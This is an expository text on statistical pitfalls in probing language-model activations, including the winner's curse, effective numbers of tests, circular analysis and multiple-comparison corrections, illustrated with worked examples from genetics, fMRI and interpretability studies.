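With 100 outputs per group, d is t × √(2/100), so an average |t| of 3.88 corresponds to d = 0.55. The bell-curve formula converts this to an AUROC of Φ(0.39) ≈ 0.65. Ranking the dimensions by AUROC instead of t gives nearly the same result. Under the null hypothesis, each AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041, so a value 3.8 standard deviations above 0.5 is 0.66.

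The table shows the average d of the dimension with the largest difference when no dimension truly differs, with the corresponding AUROC in brackets. The figures are for independent dimensions whose values follow a bell curve. BERT has 768 dimensions, and 400,000 is close to the number of neurons in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Outputs per group | 768 candidates | 4,096 candidates | 400,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
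| 20 | 1.16 (0.79) | 1.34 (0.83) | 1.81 (0.90) |
| 100 | 0.48 (0.63) | 0.55 (0.65) | 0.70 (0.69) |
| 1,000 | 0.15 (0.54) | 0.17 (0.55) | 0.22 (0.56) |

The number of outputs matters much more than the number of candidates. Going from 4,096 candidates to 400,000 raises the largest d from 0.55 to 0.70, and about 60% more outputs would bring it back to 0.55. With 20 outputs per group, the largest d is typically above 1 even among BERT's 768 dimensions, well above the 0.8 conventionally considered a large effect. With 1,000 per group, a d of 0.55 would be far larger than chance produces in any column of the table.

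A baseline must use the same search as the result it is compared with. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a direction can distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary user prompts, using 100 texts of each kind. As a control, it projects the same texts onto ten random directions per layer and finds AUROCs close to 0.5 in all six models. Their narrow spread around 0.5 shows that the random directions barely separate the groups. The average would be about 0.5 even if they separated the groups well, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and the AUROCs of two opposite directions average 0.5.

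This control suits the paper's own direction, which came from a set of contrasting pairs separate from the 200 test texts. It would be far too lenient for a dimension chosen by searching those texts. That dimension should be compared with the best of 4,096 null candidates, at about 0.65.

### Correlated dimensions and the effective number of tests

Real dimensions are correlated, so 4,096 tests offer fewer than 4,096 independent chances of a large t. Geneticists have the same problem, because neighbouring genetic markers tend to be inherited together. They describe it with an effective number of tests, the number of independent tests that would be equally likely to produce at least one false positive. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, write it as

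$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\alpha_{\text{loc}})}$$

where α_loc is the p-value threshold for each test and α the resulting probability of at least one false positive in the whole set.

Their calculations for 1,000 tests show that moderate correlation changes little. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.1, the thresholds they report imply an effective number of about 961 tests. This falls to 844 at a correlation of 0.2 and 484 at 0.4. The reduction is smaller if the correlation is strong only between neighbours and fades with distance. With a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent tests, the effective number is 985. For a block of 1,000 real markers on chromosome 22, Halle and colleagues found an effective number of 702.

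Clarke and Hall (2009), in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*, explain why correlation matters little for extreme values. In their model, each statistic is a weighted sum of random disturbances, and neighbouring statistics share some of them. If very large disturbances are rare, a statistic becomes extreme only when several moderately large ones add up. Neighbouring statistics combine the shared disturbances differently, so they usually aren't extreme too. As the number of tests grows, the false positives behave more like those from independent tests.

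Heavy-tailed statistics are the exception, because a single huge disturbance can push several neighbours over the threshold together. Clarke and Hall find that t-statistics are usually safe from this unless the number of tests is extremely large. However, their model covers only dependence between neighbours. The dimensions of an activation vector have no natural order, and a few strong factors may affect most of them.

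Even a large reduction in the effective number has a modest effect on the winner, because the maximum depends on its logarithm. With 100 outputs per group:

| Effective number of tests | Average largest \|t\| | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.9 | 0.55 |
| 2,048 | 3.7 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.39 |

The effective number of tests can be much higher than the number of effective dimensions in the activation vectors. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these vectors often have only tens to hundreds of effective dimensions, meaning that most of their variation lies in a much smaller space. Suppose each of the 4,096 dimensions is a different random mixture of the same 50 independent factors. The largest |t| would then average about 3.6, much closer to the 3.9 for 4,096 independent dimensions than to the 2.5 for 50.

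Several methods in genetics estimate the effective number of tests from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variation lies along each of its main axes. Halle and colleagues show that these estimates can be far off. On the chromosome 22 block, where the correct figure was 702, four such methods gave values from 397 to 994. When tests outnumber observations, the number of observations also limits some estimates. A correlation matrix estimated from 200 outputs has at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues, so a method that counts them cannot give a figure above 199, even for 4,096 independent dimensions.

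Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it leaves each output's vector intact, which preserves the correlations. After each shuffle, the researcher records the smallest of the 4,096 p-values. For M independent tests, the smallest p-value averages 1/(M + 1), so averaging the recorded values over many shuffles gives an estimate of M.

*Cell Specific eQTL Analysis without Sorting Cells*, a study of how genetic variants affect gene activity, used a version of this method for 13,124 correlated tests. The smallest p-value averaged 8.15 × 10⁻⁵ over the permutations. Dividing 0.5 by this average gave the paper's estimate of 6,134 effective tests, about half the actual number. The formula above gives about 12,270 for the same average, so correlation would have lowered the effective number of tests by only about 7%.

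### Searches that nobody counts

Correlation lowers the effective number of tests, but a researcher's choices before the final analysis raise it. Someone might start with the last token at a middle layer, find nothing striking, try some later layers, switch to the average over all tokens, and report the version with the clearest result. The paper would then describe a search of 4,096 dimensions. If the researcher tried all 32 layers with both ways of reading the vectors, the search covered 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 candidates. If those candidates were independent, the largest d would average 0.69 instead of 0.55.

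The true figure lies between the two, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes on the last eight layers of a 36-layer model to predict whether it would solve a programming task. All eight layers had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878. When Di Cicco repeated the choice of layer on 50 random splits of the 444 tasks, layer 30 came first most often, but only 16 times. The choice of "best layer" depended largely on which tasks were in the training set, but choosing among eight layers that performed almost equally could not have inflated the result much.

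Di Cicco also warns that picking the layer with the highest test score would leak test data into the choice and bias the result upwards. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing all 32 layers on training data only. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares layers using the best direction at each one, and acknowledges that it chose these directions on the same held-out data used for its reported scores. It notes that this "favors every layer alike", which protects the comparison between layers, but the scores themselves can still be inflated. The inflation is probably small in one of its datasets, which has 4,000 questions.

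Other advice encourages searching without mentioning the statistical bias it introduces. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer was never the best one for detecting social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT, and that using the best layer improved the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.060. It recommends scanning the layers of each model, which takes "one forward pass and a handful of probe fits" of computation. But if a researcher uses the same data to find the best layer and to measure its advantage over the last one, the measured advantage can never be negative, so it will be positive on average even when all layers are equally good.

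A researcher who ranks the dimensions by raw difference, t and AUROC, then reports the most impressive of the three top results, has searched three lists. Trying several rules for excluding outputs, or for deciding which answers count as correct, widens the search in the same way. None of these choices is improper, but a reader who knows only the number of dimensions will underestimate how large a difference chance could have produced.

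### The best direction separates anything

Many researchers look for a direction instead of a single dimension. This is a much larger search, because a direction can give each of the 4,096 dimensions any weight. With 200 outputs, some direction always separates the two groups unless the vectors are redundant in an unusual way.

The argument takes a few lines of linear algebra. Put the activation vectors into a table X with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, and let y be a list of 200 targets, +1 for each correct output and −1 for each incorrect one. A direction w that separates the groups perfectly is a solution of

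$$Xw = y$$

These are 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the 200 vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there are infinitely many solutions for every y. With any of these solutions, every correct output has a projection of exactly +1 and every incorrect one exactly −1. The AUROC is 1, and d is infinite because there is no variation within the groups. The argument holds whatever the labels mean, so it applies to all 2²⁰⁰ ways of labelling the outputs, including by alphabetical order or coin toss.

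On a flat sheet, any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other two. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) states more generally that n + 1 points in n dimensions that do not all lie in one hyperplane form a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle, and are linearly separable.

Perfect separation does not even require as many dimensions as outputs. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) gives the probability that some direction separates n randomly labelled points in p dimensions, with the threshold fixed at zero:

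$$\Pr(\text{separable}) = 2^{-(n-1)}\left[\binom{n-1}{0}+\binom{n-1}{1}+\cdots+\binom{n-1}{p-1}\right]$$

For 200 outputs, the probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 around 100 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Probability of perfect separation |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 120 | 99.8% |
| 200 or more | 100% |

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no unusually large group of them lies in a common subspace. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that real data often violate this assumption, and that fewer labellings are then separable. For example, duplicate prompts produce identical vectors, which no direction can separate if their labels differ.

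Still, perfect separation is common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked the training sets of six datasets at 28 layers each and found a perfectly separating direction in 152 of the 168 cases. A perfect training score is therefore too common to distinguish one layer or dataset from another. Those labels were real, so the result does not show that random labels would also have been separable.

Simpler methods also overfit badly. A popular choice of direction is the difference between the two group averages, which requires no fitting beyond calculating them. If all 4,096 dimensions are independent noise with the same spread, projections onto this direction have a d of about √(4,096 × 2/100) = 9.05 on the outputs used to compute it. The best single dimension has a d of only 0.55 on the same data. If the noise were confined to 100 dimensions, the projections would still have a d of 1.4 and an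 AUROC of 0.84.

High dimensionality alone can let a probe score perfectly on its training data, but not on new data. *To See or To Please* (2026) randomly assigned labels to activation vectors from three vision-language models, trained probes to predict the labels, and scored them on held-out samples. Across 1,000 samples, the average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. On the same vectors, probes distinguished inputs with the image from inputs without it at least 99% of the time.

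### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A famous neuroscience study shows what an uncorrected search can find. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and followed the usual protocol, showing it photographs of people in social situations. They then ran a t-test on each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest.

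Sixteen voxels were significant at p < 0.001. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity, and the cluster as a whole also had a p-value of 0.001. When Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

The salmon search was about as large as the one in the running example, because it looked only for increases in the signal, and the largest of 8,064 one-sided statistics has almost the same distribution as the largest of 4,096 values of |t|. Chance alone would produce about eight voxels at p < 0.001, and the analysis kept only groups of at least three. The sixteen voxels it found exceed that number, but the scans had been smoothed, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives tended to occur in clusters.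 The analysis also ignored the correlation between successive scans, which can make t too large, just as treating repeated outputs from one question as independent can.

In the journal article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues also counted how many studies corrected for multiple tests. In *NeuroImage*, a leading journal in the field, 193 of the 260 relevant papers from 2008 did, compared with only 9 of 42 posters at a conference session.

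*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) transfers the experiment to language models, with an untrained BERT network with random weights in place of the salmon. The paper runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averages the activation vectors over the tokens of each sentence. It then computes principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and correlates each component at each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. The resulting map has one cell per layer and component, coloured where p < 0.05. Many readers would take the coloured cells for places where the network represents sentiment.

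Correlation with a two-valued label is equivalent to Student's t-test and gives the same p-value. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 is significant, even though the component accounts for only 1.3% of the variance in the labels. One cell in twenty would be coloured by chance. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons and calls these chance results the easy case because the correction removes them. The caption more cautiously describes the correlations only as "not expected to survive".

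The salmon analogy is imperfect because an untrained network's activation vectors still depend on the words of the review, whereas a dead fish takes in nothing from a photograph. The paper also reports that a simple probe on the same network predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, which would not happen if the activations were pure noise. Some of the coloured cells may therefore reflect a real difference in vocabulary between positive and negative reviews.

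## Why the largest real difference is overestimated

If some dimensions really differ between correct and incorrect outputs, the search may find one of them, but its estimated effect size will usually still be too high. Correcting the test for the number of dimensions doesn't prevent this, because the correction adjusts the test of whether a difference exists, not the estimate of its size.

### True effect plus error

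The effect size a researcher measures on dimension i has two parts:

$$\hat d_i = d_i + e_i$$

Here dᵢ is the true effect, the value that unlimited outputs would give, and eᵢ is the error from using only these 200 outputs. With 100 outputs per group, the errors average about zero and have a standard deviation of √(2/100) ≈ 0.14. If the researcher chose the dimension in advance, the error is as likely to be positive as negative, and the estimate is right on average.

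Ranking changes this. A dimension reaches the top because its true effect is large, because its error happens to push the estimate away from zero, or both. To see that the winner's estimate can't be too low on average, let b be the dimension with the largest true effect. In every dataset the winner's estimate is at least as large as b's, since otherwise b would have won. Therefore

$$E\,|\hat d_{\text{winner}}| \;\ge\; E\,|\hat d_b| \;\ge\; |d_b| \;\ge\; E\,|d_{\text{winner}}|$$

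The second step holds because an average of absolute values is at least the absolute value of the average, and the third holds because no dimension has a larger true effect than b. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore too high compared with both its own true effect and the largest true effect among all 4,096 dimensions. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

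### All 4,096 dimensions have the same effect

Suppose the model spreads information about correctness evenly, so that every dimension has a true d of 0.30, and the errors are independent. The largest of 4,096 normally distributed errors averages 3.63 standard deviations. (The figure was 3.80 without any real effect because errors in both directions counted.) The largest observed d therefore averages about 0.30 + 3.63 × 0.141 = 0.81, and the heavier tails of the t-distribution raise it to 0.84. The bell-curve formula converts this to an AUROC of 0.72, but the dimension's true AUROC is 0.58.

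The researcher would be right that this dimension differs between the groups, but its true effect is about a third of the estimate and no larger than that of the other 4,095 dimensions. A follow-up study planned around the estimate of d = 0.84 would use 24 new outputs per group to have an 80% chance of p < 0.05. Because the true d is 0.30, that sample size gives only about a 17% chance, so the replication would probably fail even though the difference is real.

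### One real dimension among 4,095 unrelated ones

Suppose that only one dimension has a true d of 0.30 and the others have a true d of zero. Its t-statistic averages 2.1, while the largest |t| among the unrelated dimensions averages 3.9. The real dimension ranks first in only about 5% of datasets, when sampling error makes its difference look much larger than it is. In a typical dataset, more than a hundred unrelated dimensions rank above it.

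When the dimension with the real difference comes first, its d averages 0.59, almost twice the true value of 0.30. In the other 95% of datasets, the researcher reports an unrelated dimension with a d of about 0.55. Because these values are so close, the researcher can learn little from the size of the reported effect about whether the difference is real. Over many repetitions, the reported d averages about 0.55, but the true d of the reported dimensions averages only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.

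### A real dimension that passes a strict threshold

A careful researcher would report the dimension only if it passed a threshold corrected for the number of tests. The Bonferroni rule divides 0.05 by 4,096, giving a p-value threshold of about 0.000012. With 100 outputs per group, this requires a |t| of at least 4.49, or a d of at least 0.63. A dimension with a true d of 0.30 can therefore pass only if its estimated d is more than double that.

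The average estimate among those that pass follows from the truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below some point removed. Let c be the smallest d that passes, σ the standard deviation of the error, and a = (c − d)/σ the number of standard deviations by which the error must exceed zero. The bell curve's density φ has the derivative −zφ(z), so

$$\int_a^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(a)$$

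Dividing by the probability of passing, 1 − Φ(a), gives the average standardised error among the estimates that pass. Multiplying it by σ and adding the true effect gives

$$E[\hat d \mid \hat d > c] = d + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

With c = 0.635, d = 0.30 and σ = 0.141, a is 2.37 and the fraction is about 2.70, so the average is 0.30 + 0.141 × 2.70 = 0.68. The formula ignores estimates that pass in the wrong direction, which practically never occur here. The same calculation for more lenient thresholds shows how the bias grows with strictness:

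| Threshold | Smallest d that passes | How often a true d of 0.30 passes | Average d when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 0.28 | 56% | 0.40 |
| p < 0.001 | 0.47 | 11% | 0.54 |
| p < 0.05/4,096 | 0.63 | 1% | 0.68 |

After the correction, unrelated dimensions rarely pass the test, as intended. Dimensions with a weak but real difference also rarely pass, and those that do look much stronger than they are.

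### Sample size, number of candidates and the gap to the next dimension

Using more outputs reduces the errors, but how much this helps depends on the other dimensions. The table shows the same three calculations for larger samples, always with a true d of 0.30.

| Outputs per group | All dimensions real: winner's average d | One real dimension: how often it comes first | How often it passes Bonferroni | Average d when it passes |
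|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 5% | 1% | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.56 | 66% | 44% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | over 99% | 99% | 0.30 |

With 1,000 outputs per group, if only one dimension truly differs between the groups, it almost always shows the largest difference and passes the test, and its estimated d is accurate. If all dimensions differ equally, the largest estimated d is still about 50% too high. The test has enough data to detect all of these differences, but their ranking depends entirely on sampling error.

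The number of candidates matters less, as it did when no dimension was real. With 100 outputs per group and a true d of 0.30 for every candidate, the largest observed d averages 0.38 with two candidates, 0.67 with 100, and 1.00 with 400,000. A large share of the bias comes from the first few comparisons, so a researcher who compares only ten dimensions and reports the largest d already gets 0.52 on average.

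Two candidates are enough to show the role of the gap. Let their true effects differ by Δ, and let their errors be independent with standard deviation σ. The difference between the errors, D = e₁ − e₂, has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the better dimension wins when D > −Δ. For a given D, the two errors average D/2 and −D/2. Averaging the winner's error over all values of D, with the same integral as before, gives

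$$\text{bias} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

In the running example, √2σ is 0.2. The bias is 0.08 if the two dimensions have equal true effects, 0.05 if the effects differ by 0.2, 0.01 if they differ by 0.4, and below 0.001 if they differ by 0.6. The bias is also smaller when the dimensions' errors are positively correlated, because shared errors don't affect which dimension has the larger estimate. With equal true effects and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 0.08 to about 0.025.

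The bias is therefore negligible when one dimension is so far ahead of the others that it would rank first in almost any sample. A single dimension with a true d of 1.0 among unrelated ones meets this condition even with 100 outputs per group. There is also no bias if the researcher chose the dimension in advance and would have reported it whatever the result.

### Inflated discoveries in medicine and psychology

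Some of the early descriptions of this problem came from geneticists. According to Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, researchers who crossed plants or animals to locate genes called it the "Beavis effect" before researchers studying human genes discussed it as the winner's curse. Ioannidis sets aside false findings and asks whether researchers report true associations at the right size when they first publish them.

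He illustrates the bias by simulating studies that compare how often two groups had some exposure. In the first simulations, the true odds ratio is 1.10, where 1 means no association. Among the studies that reached p < 0.05, the median odds ratio was 1.23 with 1,000 people per group and 1.51 with 250. When the true odds ratio was 1.25 and each group had 50 people, the median among studies that reached p < 0.05 was 2.73.

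The activity of 70 genes predicts the course of breast cancer, but less well than early studies suggested. The first study and a replication with 19 patients both found almost perfect sensitivity. In a later group of 307 women, sensitivity was 90% but specificity was only 40%, and the AUROC for survival was 0.648. Ioannidis considers the genes' predictive value beyond doubt, but a modest predictor is much less useful to a doctor than an almost perfect one.

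Flexible analysis adds to the inflation by giving researchers more results to choose from. In one simulated dataset of 250 participants, Ioannidis obtained odds ratios from 1.48 to 2.88 by changing which variables he adjusted for, excluding up to 10% of participants and reclassifying 2% of the data. The estimate may instead be slightly too low if researchers check their data repeatedly and an effect becomes significant only at the last check.

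Ranking dimensions can inflate the largest effect even without a significance threshold or low power, which is the probability that a study detects a real effect. Ioannidis writes that inflation requires both, but this is right only when effects are selected by a threshold. In the example with 1,000 outputs per group and equal effects, each dimension has a 99% chance of passing even the Bonferroni threshold, and the top-ranked dimension's d is still 0.46 instead of 0.30. A large sample alone is therefore not enough reason to trust that dimension's effect size.

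Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed how to calculate the threshold bias for a particular study. Their exaggeration ratio is the average absolute estimate among significant results, divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. In the running example, it is about 1.3 for a dimension chosen in advance and tested at p < 0.05, and 2.3 at the Bonferroni threshold. Lu, Qiu and Deng later derived a closed formula for the ratio in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*.

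Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% in the other groups, a difference of 8 percentage points with a p-value of 0.015. But earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around one point or less, and this sample was too small for a difference below about 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference was one point, significant estimates would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

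The calculation requires an assumption about the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. Outside evidence is often missing for activation vectors, where a researcher may be the first to test a given layer of a given model. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues more generally that these statistics do not help researchers design studies or interpret results. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Lakens quotes Gelman as seeing mainly "rhetorical value" in the calculations. This surprised Lakens because the 2014 article recommends performing them both before and after data collection. The two sides disagree about how useful the ratio is, but both accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates. The ratio is also an average over many studies, so dividing a single estimate by it doesn't recover the true effect.

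### Implausible correlations in brain scans

Neuroscientists argued about the same bias in 2009, in a setting much closer to a search over dimensions. Studies of emotion and personality had reported correlations above 0.8 between questionnaire scores and activity in a brain region. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that noisy measurements limit how high an observed correlation can be. If the questionnaires have a reliability of 0.8 and the scans have a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect relationship should produce an observed correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), which they give as about 0.74.

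They asked the researchers who wrote 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and received answers about 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had computed a correlation for every voxel, selected voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Some reported only the voxel with the highest correlation, just as the researcher in the running example reports only the dimension with the largest difference.

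Vul and colleagues applied this procedure to pure noise by simulating experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. Averaging the voxels that correlated positively with a random score at p < 0.01 produced very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. A plot of a selected dimension can mislead in the same way, because it shows the errors that helped the dimension get selected along with any real difference. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

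One of their cases shows that selection can create a false contrast. A study of jealousy found a brain region whose activity correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another where the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had selected the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. This selection inflated only the high figures, so the difference between the sexes would have looked large even if none existed. Someone who selects the best dimension in one language model and then finds a smaller effect in another would face the same problem.

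Several replies appeared with the article. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager defended the original studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain is a valid single test of where a correlation exists, and that the plotted values only describe its result. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), considered the article's argument overstated and its valid points already familiar to the field. Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), described the problem as selection bias, which was already known and also occurs outside brain imaging.

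Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were too high but blamed small samples and strict thresholds. With 20 subjects and a threshold of p < 0.005, only correlations of at least 0.6 can be significant. In 10,000 simulated tests with a true correlation of 0.4, the significant correlations averaged 0.69. This overestimation occurs even if the researcher defined the brain region beforehand, as long as readers pay attention only to significant results. Yarkoni also cites a study with 14 subjects that found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a follow-up with 53 subjects that found −0.28.

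His most important point for activation vectors is that low power can make a widespread effect look local. If half the brain has a modest correlation with a trait, a small study will detect only a few spots, each with a very high estimated correlation. The same happens in the example where all 4,096 dimensions have d = 0.30. Only about 40 would pass the Bonferroni threshold, with an average estimated d of nearly 0.7, and a researcher might conclude that the model stores correctness in a small set of specialised dimensions.

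Vul and colleagues noted in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009) that even defenders of the original studies conceded that the correlations were inflated. They rejected the claim that the values were only descriptive, citing an article that compared its selected correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained "nearly five times the variance" that a questionnaire did. They also reported that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from analyses that reused the data.

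The size of the inflation was mostly unknown, because few researchers had repeated their analyses. Vul and colleagues had heard of only one reanalysis. It used different data for selection and measurement, and the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which reduced the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%. The two explanations for the inflation complement each other, because small samples make the errors large and a search over thousands of voxels picks the largest of them.

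### Circular analysis

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, described a wider class of errors, which they call circular analysis or double dipping. An analysis is circular if it uses the same data to select what to study and to measure the result, unless the two steps would be statistically independent when no effect exists. They checked all 134 brain-scan studies that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to judge. The researchers did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 studies were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result.

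Their first demonstration is also relevant to training probes. They used all of the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, and only then split it into training and test sets. On the test set, a classifier appeared to identify with over 90% accuracy which of two tasks a person was performing. It was equally accurate on random numbers. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy at identifying the task fell to chance. Accuracy at identifying the type of object the person was viewing fell to about 75%, which was still significantly above chance.

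A researcher could make this mistake in the running example by picking the 50 highest-ranked dimensions on all 200 outputs, then training a probe on half of the outputs and testing it on the other half. Even if the dimensions were independent noise, a probe that weights each dimension by its difference in the training half would classify nearly 90% of the test half correctly, because the test outputs' labels were used to select the dimensions.

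In the second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a valid correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the measured difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise raised their response to A, and the same noise made A look stronger than B.

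Circularity can also arise without a search for the largest effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in neurons' firing rates after a manipulation. They then group the neurons by initial rate and find that low rates rose and high rates fell. Some neurons were in the low group only because of a chance dip, so their rates would tend to rise again even without the manipulation.

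### A measurement among attention heads

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured how much a selected result shrinks inside a language model. It covers 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, make up 1,024 of those locations. The results are correlations for whole heads, each of which produces 128 numbers, and not t-tests on single dimensions, so the amounts of shrinkage don't transfer directly to the running example.

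Robbani tested whether demographic groups with similar opinions also have similar vectors in the model. An example of a group is Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, he measured the distance between their answers in real surveys and the distance between the model's vectors for them, then correlated the two distances across pairs. He then found the head with the highest correlation and corrected for the search in two ways. First, he selected the head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. Second, he selected it using half of the groups and scored it on the rest.

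| Groups defined by | Best head, selected and scored on the same data | Scored on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The correlation fell by 15% to 20% for age and party, and by 29% to 53% for race and religion. The winner's curse may not explain the whole drop. The original scores used vectors averaged over four wordings, and a single held-out wording gives a noisier measurement. Selecting a head using half of the groups can also pick a worse one than selecting it using all of them.

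Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that the gap between candidates matters. When Robbani repeated the selection on 200 random halves of the groups, it picked the same head 87 times for religion and party, where the loss was moderate. For race and religion, it picked no head more than 22 times.

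## Correcting the significance level for thousands of tests

When no dimension differs between the groups, the largest of 4,096 values of |t| still averages 3.9. The usual cutoff for a single test, about 2.0, is therefore too low for judging the largest difference. Stricter cutoffs account for the number of tests. Some limit the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the dimensions declared significant. The methods also differ in what they assume about correlations between dimensions.

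### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni rule limits the familywise error rate to α by requiring a p-value of at most α/m in each of m tests. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If m₀ of the dimensions have no real difference, then

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \;\le\; m_0\cdot\frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha$$

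This holds no matter how the dimensions are correlated, as long as each p-value is valid on its own. In the running example, the rule requires a |t| of at least 4.49, as calculated earlier.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer dimensions. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The looser thresholds are safe because every dimension accepted before the first false positive is real, so at least m₀ tests remain at that point and the threshold is at most α/m₀.

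With thousands of dimensions, the improvement is tiny. After 100 dimensions have passed, the threshold for the next one is 0.05/3,996, which lowers the required |t| by less than 0.01.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who wants a list of promising dimensions may accept a few errors in exchange for a longer list. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank k for which

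$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then classifies the k dimensions with the smallest p-values as significant. Here are ten invented p-values with the thresholds for α = q = 0.05. The last column is for the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, a stricter variant described below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
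| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0170 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7–10 | 0.12 to 0.81 | all fail | all fail | all fail | all fail |
| **Significant** | | **1** | **2** | **5** | **1** |

The third p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but it still counts as significant because the fifth p-value meets its threshold. A cutoff of 0.023 would produce at most 10 × 0.023 = 0.23 false positives on average. Five dimensions are at or below that cutoff, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.23/5, or 4.6%.

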